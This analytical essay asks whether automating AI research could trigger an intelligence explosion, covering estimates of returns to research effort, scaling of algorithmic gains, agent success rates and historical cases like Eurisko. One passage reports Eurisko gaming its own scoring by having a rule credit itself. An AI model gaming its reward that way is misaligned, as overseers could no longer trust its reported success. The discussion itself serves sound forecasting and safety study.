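Researchers can avoid many large experiments if results from small ones carry over. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. They assume this advantage stays constant, but AI systems that were better than people at extrapolating from small experiments would increase it and relieve the bottleneck.

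Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how far results carry over. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They defined a new method's gain, f(C), so that if an old method needs computing C to reach a certain performance, the new one needs C/f(C). The gain carries over from one scale to another if f is about the same for every C.

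Researchers removed modern features one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most features gave a gain of less than twofold. An early Transformer without the later features improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so these gains seemed to hold at larger scales within the range tested. But the gains did not combine fully. Multiplying them, including the gain from switching to Transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold total improvement over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, while the measured total was 7.9-fold. An automatic search that scored each improvement separately and multiplied the gains would have overestimated the combined gain almost threefold.

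The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, by contrast, grew with the amount of computing used. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more computing. Extrapolating the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77. A researcher who compared the two designs only in small experiments would have seen that the Transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow.

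A second change was in the balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule, based on fairly small models, that put most of any extra computing into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger ones. The 2020 rule was not portable, because it wasted computing when applied to large models.

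Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, by 2023, the improvements they studied had together produced a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. The switch to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the better balance a factor of 3.7, or about 1,300 together. Because gains multiply, their shares should be compared using logarithms, and log 1,300 is 88 per cent of log 3,360. Most of the measured progress therefore came from two changes whose value grew with computing power.

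The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with computing, which matters for forecasts in which algorithms improve while computing stays fixed. Computing for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage kept increasing even without new inventions. Anyone measuring progress against an LSTM would have counted that increase as better algorithms, but it would have stopped if computing had stopped growing.

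The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the leading models of 2023. They also had to assume which rule developers followed in balancing model size against the amount of training text. More recently, Ricursive Intelligence's Ripple-65B gained efficiency from changes chosen on smaller models. This is encouraging for small experiments because it shows that useful changes can still work at a much larger scale, but it doesn't show how many good changes the small tests missed.

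### From tests to ordinary work

An AI system's code, unlike Thompson's circuit, normally runs the same way on any suitable computer. It is less clear whether abilities that improved on well-defined tasks carry over to other work. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor perception.

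OpenAI's internal results also fall short of the test scores. In September the company said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November figures, reported by The Rundown AI, cover the tasks that researchers delegated.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
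|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded about half the time on two- to four-hour tasks, roughly a tenth of the length that the best public models managed in METR's tests. The improvement since March is large, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

The lack of an automatic score explains only part of the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). People can test inference code by running it, so other difficulties must matter too, such as fitting new code into a large existing system.

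Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger when people need reliable results. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, benchmark-based estimates give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's. By the same method, the best models of early September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

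Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capabilities. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported was 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, and the same model's horizon at 80 per cent would be shorter. Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible. If a quarter of requests cannot succeed, for example because the idea behind them is wrong, no agent can reach 80 per cent. The results at 50 per cent are less sensitive to both problems and still show a large gap.

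Portability between computers no longer limits software. Moving improvements from small models to large ones is easier than moving circuits between Thompson's chips was, because many small gains carry over, but portability is still a limit for changes whose value depends on scale. Gains on well-defined tests also do not carry over fully to ordinary research, where agents perform much worse but are improving quickly.

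## What the record adds to arguments about recursive improvement

### Good's argument, step by step

The argument that machines could improve themselves without limit is older than evolvable hardware. I. J. Good set it out in 1965, starting from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine, in the wording given in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument has four steps:

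1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than any person.
3. It could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good believed somebody would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but this has little bearing on the other steps in his argument, which concern what would happen once the machine existed.

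The machine would by definition be a better designer than the people who designed it, so it could plausibly design a machine better than itself. But an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain halves each time. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good assumed that the gains would not shrink like this, and he did not consider how long each design would take to test.

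Evolvable hardware never tested the whole argument for recursive improvement, because no evolutionary algorithm came close to surpassing people at design in general. Its history is relevant only to the argument's assumption about gains. Evolved multipliers show that the difficulty of the next design can grow far faster than any benefit from the last success.

### The returns to research effort

Economists have a number for the balance between gains and difficulty. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research and that the amount of computing stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many automated researchers the same computers can run, and let E be the total research effort. Whitfill and Wu's equation for the progress of algorithms, written as a growth rate, then becomes:

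growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

β, which is 1 − φ, measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ is again the effect of extra effort. Doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers, so E also doubles. Each doubling of A then takes 2^β / 2^λ times as long as the one before. This ratio corresponds to d / g for the evolved circuits, with 2^β as the growth in difficulty and 2^λ as the speed-up.

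The returns to research effort, r = λ / β, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with no further outside inputs. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

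In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which r is above 1. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares their case with one that has the same λ but an r of 0.83, which is Epoch AI's estimate for computer chess.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 1.39 | Time if r = 0.83 |
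|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 6.7 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 10 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 22 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 8.5 years |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months as it is today. In the second, progress keeps slowing down, but software still becomes 512 times more efficient within a decade, so a fizzle could still bring large changes.

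The speed of the first case depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although Chan and colleagues warn that researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. Forethought, a research organization, uses a median value of 0.6. With that value and the same r, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. Forecasters who expect progress to accelerate can therefore disagree about whether governments would have time to respond.

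### Estimates on both sides of 1

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how much each new version improves its play and keep records of the tests they run. Epoch AI used these records to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is little more than one standard error away, so even here it is uncertain whether r is above or below 1.

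*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. This measure misses ideas from outside each field. For example, the residual connection, a design feature of current language models, owes much to work in computer vision. Counting such outside work might raise the estimates, because effort in the wider field probably grew more slowly.

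Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it five times. It doubles the estimate to 2.8 because better training makes AI systems more capable as well as more efficient, then raises it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training. It then lowers it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. The result is close to the starting point mainly because the guesses cancel out, with the upward adjustments multiplying the estimate by almost three and the downward ones dividing it by a little over three.

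Forethought says that nobody should trust the exact numbers in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* A reader on LessWrong worried that the paper's formal presentation would make its guesses look like evidence. The paper's estimate of the initial speed-up from automating research came partly from asking five laboratory employees.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli argues that a single r obscures the difference between efficiency (more AI labour from the same computing) and capability (fewer tasks that only people can do). If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli therefore estimates a separate return for each, and both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

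The efficiency estimate of 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency at a fixed level of performance, 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). The capability estimate is 3.45, much further above 1. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and come from the past.

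| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | several fields of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | efficiency of AI systems in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

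The row on Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson comes from Tadepalli's paper. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and Forethought chose its own by judgement.

The largest disagreement is over how much to reduce estimates for limited computing. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of the growth in research output comes from computing when both inputs grow equally. If only labour grows, their estimates fall by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Forethought cut its estimate for much the same reason, but only by a quarter, partly because the number of experiments as large as the newest models has not been rising anyway. A two-thirds cut would have brought Forethought's estimate below 1 before the last adjustment.

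Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so it compares efficiency only with growth in staff. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, staff and computing together grow by about 1.15 a year. Dividing by that instead of by 0.86, the growth in staff alone, would lower Tadepalli's efficiency estimate from 1.07 to 0.8. These estimates are so close to the threshold that a reasonable change in one assumption can reverse the forecast.

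### Where the main positions differ

Chan and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, think software alone could produce a rapid acceleration. They emphasize that a company can put improved software to work almost immediately. They also estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 to do a day's research. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that, once AI has fully automated AI research, at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year.

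Evolvable hardware gives little reason to reject this position, because its products almost never improved the next search, whereas AI systems now do. But it does give a reason to doubt that a large workforce is enough, since each step up in Koza's ranking of results took about ten times as much computing. Twenty million automated researchers would be a huge increase in effort, but how much progress they would produce depends on r.

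Other researchers expect computing or experiments to limit acceleration. Whitfill and Wu's condition for this is that labour cannot easily replace computing. Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software-driven explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Chan and colleagues accept that the evidence on computing is mixed, and add that training runs, which can take three months or more, might also limit acceleration.

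Thompson's experiment clearly had such a limit because his tones had to play in real time. But researchers can sometimes remove a limit like this, as Vasicek and Sekanina did for evolved logic when they replaced exhaustive tests with a proof. Automated researchers might find a similar substitute for large training experiments, but we can't tell from Vasicek and Sekanina's work whether one exists. The substitute in their case was also found by people, not by the evolved circuits.

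In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace at which it changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

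The response to evolved logic circuits fits this view well, since chip designers remained sceptical even though Vasicek's method produced much smaller circuits. But this is evidence about how fast outsiders adopt a technology, and an AI company does not have to convince another industry before it uses its own model to write training code. Progress could therefore accelerate inside a few companies while most of society changed slowly, and to that extent the first and third positions are compatible.

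Kapoor and colleagues also claim that, in research, AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards. Evolvable hardware had a similar gap. Evolution did best where engineers had a good simulator, while de Garis's plan for an artificial kitten depended on behaviours that nobody knew how to score.

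### How much a past failure should change a forecast

A past failure is informative only if it was more likely under one view of the future than under another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems can keep accelerating AI progress. This number and the others in the example are illustrative. Evolved circuits did not feed into the search for better circuits, so the field would probably have stalled either way. Say the chance of failure was 95 per cent if today's AI systems can sustain acceleration, and 99 per cent if they cannot. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

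(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.99) = 0.49

The failure lowers the forecast by one percentage point. It would have lowered it much more if engineers had built each evolved circuit into the machine that searched for the next one, and the field had still stalled. With a chance of failure of, say, 30 per cent if the forecast is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong, the same calculation would lower the forecast from 50 to 25 per cent.

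The same history counts for more against a different belief, that a method which works in small demonstrations will soon work at full size. De Garis relied on this when he went from single neural modules to a brain of a billion neurons, and he had to postpone and shrink the brain repeatedly. Suppose the forecaster gives this belief a 50 per cent chance too. If small demonstrations are a good guide, perhaps 30 per cent of fields with promising ones will disappoint. If they are a poor guide, perhaps 80 per cent will. One disappointing field then lowers the probability from 50 to 27 per cent:

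(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.27

The tone discriminator, the multipliers and the artificial brain used similar methods and in some cases the same family of chips, so their disappointing results are only partly independent. Repeating the calculation for each as if it were a separate field would count some of the same evidence more than once.

Demonstrations at several sizes are a better guide than a single impressive one. Anyone who compared the searches for 3-bit and 4-bit multipliers could have seen that the method would struggle with larger circuits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of self-editing show that an AI agent can improve its own code, but they are too few to show whether the gains would continue over thousands of rounds. Forecasts that rest on it deserve less confidence than forecasts based on AI already at work in Google's data centres or on METR's measurements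 at Anthropic, which do not require extrapolating from a toy problem.

### Eurisko and neural networks

The choice of comparison cases can determine a forecast before any calculation. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed both neural networks and "self-improvement" by machines among its topics. For decades, researchers seemed to have failed to deliver on either.

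Eurisko is closer to recursive improvement than evolvable hardware is. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it around 1980 as a successor to AM, his earlier program, which explored elementary mathematics using rules of thumb about what was worth trying. AM ran out of interesting discoveries, and Lenat thought this was because its rules could not change. In Eurisko, rules could edit other rules, so the program could improve how it searched.

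Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982 using fleets he had developed with the program. He guided the search by discarding poor results and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. The program also found ways to exploit its own scoring. One rule gained a high value by adding its name to the list of rules that had helped to discover other valuable rules.

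Progress then stalled. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown concluded that AM had done well because small changes to short programs in its language, Lisp, often produced meaningful mathematics. Similar changes to complicated rules of thumb seldom produced anything useful. Lenat decided that such a program needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

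Because Eurisko had real feedback, its failure should change the forecast more than the failure of evolvable hardware does. Suppose Eurisko had an 80 per cent chance of stalling if today's AI systems can sustain acceleration, and a 95 per cent chance if they cannot. The probability that they can then falls from 49 per cent to 45. The change is small because Eurisko ran on computers of the early 1980s and lacked the knowledge that Lenat thought it needed. Language models have acquired much of that knowledge from text, but they have not solved the problem of rules that earn high scores without being useful.

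The history of neural networks shows that a long stall need not be permanent. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, attracted great attention in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not compute some basic functions, including XOR, and interest fell. Networks with more layers could compute them, and a practical way to train them became widely known in 1986, but for years other methods often did better. In 2012 a network trained on two graphics processors, using 1.2 million labelled photographs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

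Neural networks had been a sound idea that needed more data, more computing and better training methods. One could say the same of evolvable hardware, and Whitley and colleagues argue that its early end was partly an accident of the chip market. But larger neural networks kept improving with more data and computing, while adding one bit to an evolved multiplier took hundreds of times as much work. A forecaster in 2005 could have learned more by comparing these growth rates than by counting the years each field had disappointed people.

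Neural networks are not evidence of recursive improvement either. They improved because people built faster chips and collected more data, and until recently a trained network did little to help design the next one. The fairest comparison would include only systems whose products improve the next search, and would choose them before looking at how they turned out. Eurisko qualifies, and so do chip-design tools that run on the chips they help to design. Those tools and chips improved together for decades without runaway growth, although people did much of the work in each cycle. Two or three such cases are too few for a useful base rate, so current measurements deserve more weight than any historical analogy.

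### Indicators for a forecaster

The limits that stopped evolved circuits suggest what to measure in AI research.

| Indicator | Limit | Would raise the forecast of acceleration | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency at a fixed level of performance, excluding better hardware | scaling of search | clearly faster growth than in research effort | clearly slower growth than in research effort |
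| Size of the experiments behind improvements that companies adopt | evaluation cost | small experiments remain enough as models grow | experiments have to grow in step with models |
| Expert reviews of research papers by AI agents | lack of an automatic evaluator | experts accept them about as often as papers by people | experts keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks rise |
| Combined gain from new methods in a full-size model, compared with the prediction from small ones | portability | predictions stay accurate | the shortfall grows with size |
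| Share of research work that only people can do | human labour | it keeps shrinking, including in the choice of research questions | it levels off |
| Pace of progress while computing grows no faster than before | feedback | the pace keeps rising | it rises once and then stays level or falls |

Tadepalli found that efficiency is the most useful of these to know. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model predicts an explosion, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, the returns would be about 1.6 if efficiency grew fourfold a year and about 0.5 if it grew 1.5-fold. Prices are a poor substitute for measuring efficiency, because they fall at very different rates on different tests and part of the fall comes from better hardware. Chan and colleagues cite estimates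 that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed fits either reading of the last indicator. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the company has had a one-time gain, like Google's when it switched to AlphaEvolve. A rise to three and then four times the old rate, without faster growth in computing power, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

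Outsiders cannot yet track most of these indicators. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report them, along with how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI labour. They note that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI inside AI companies or do not specify what to report.

Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments. One is to randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and see how much each group improves an algorithm. If groups with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many useful improvements, computing power would be a weaker limit than their own adjustment implies. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. That requires enough computing power to train a model as large as the newest ones, which only a few companies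 have.
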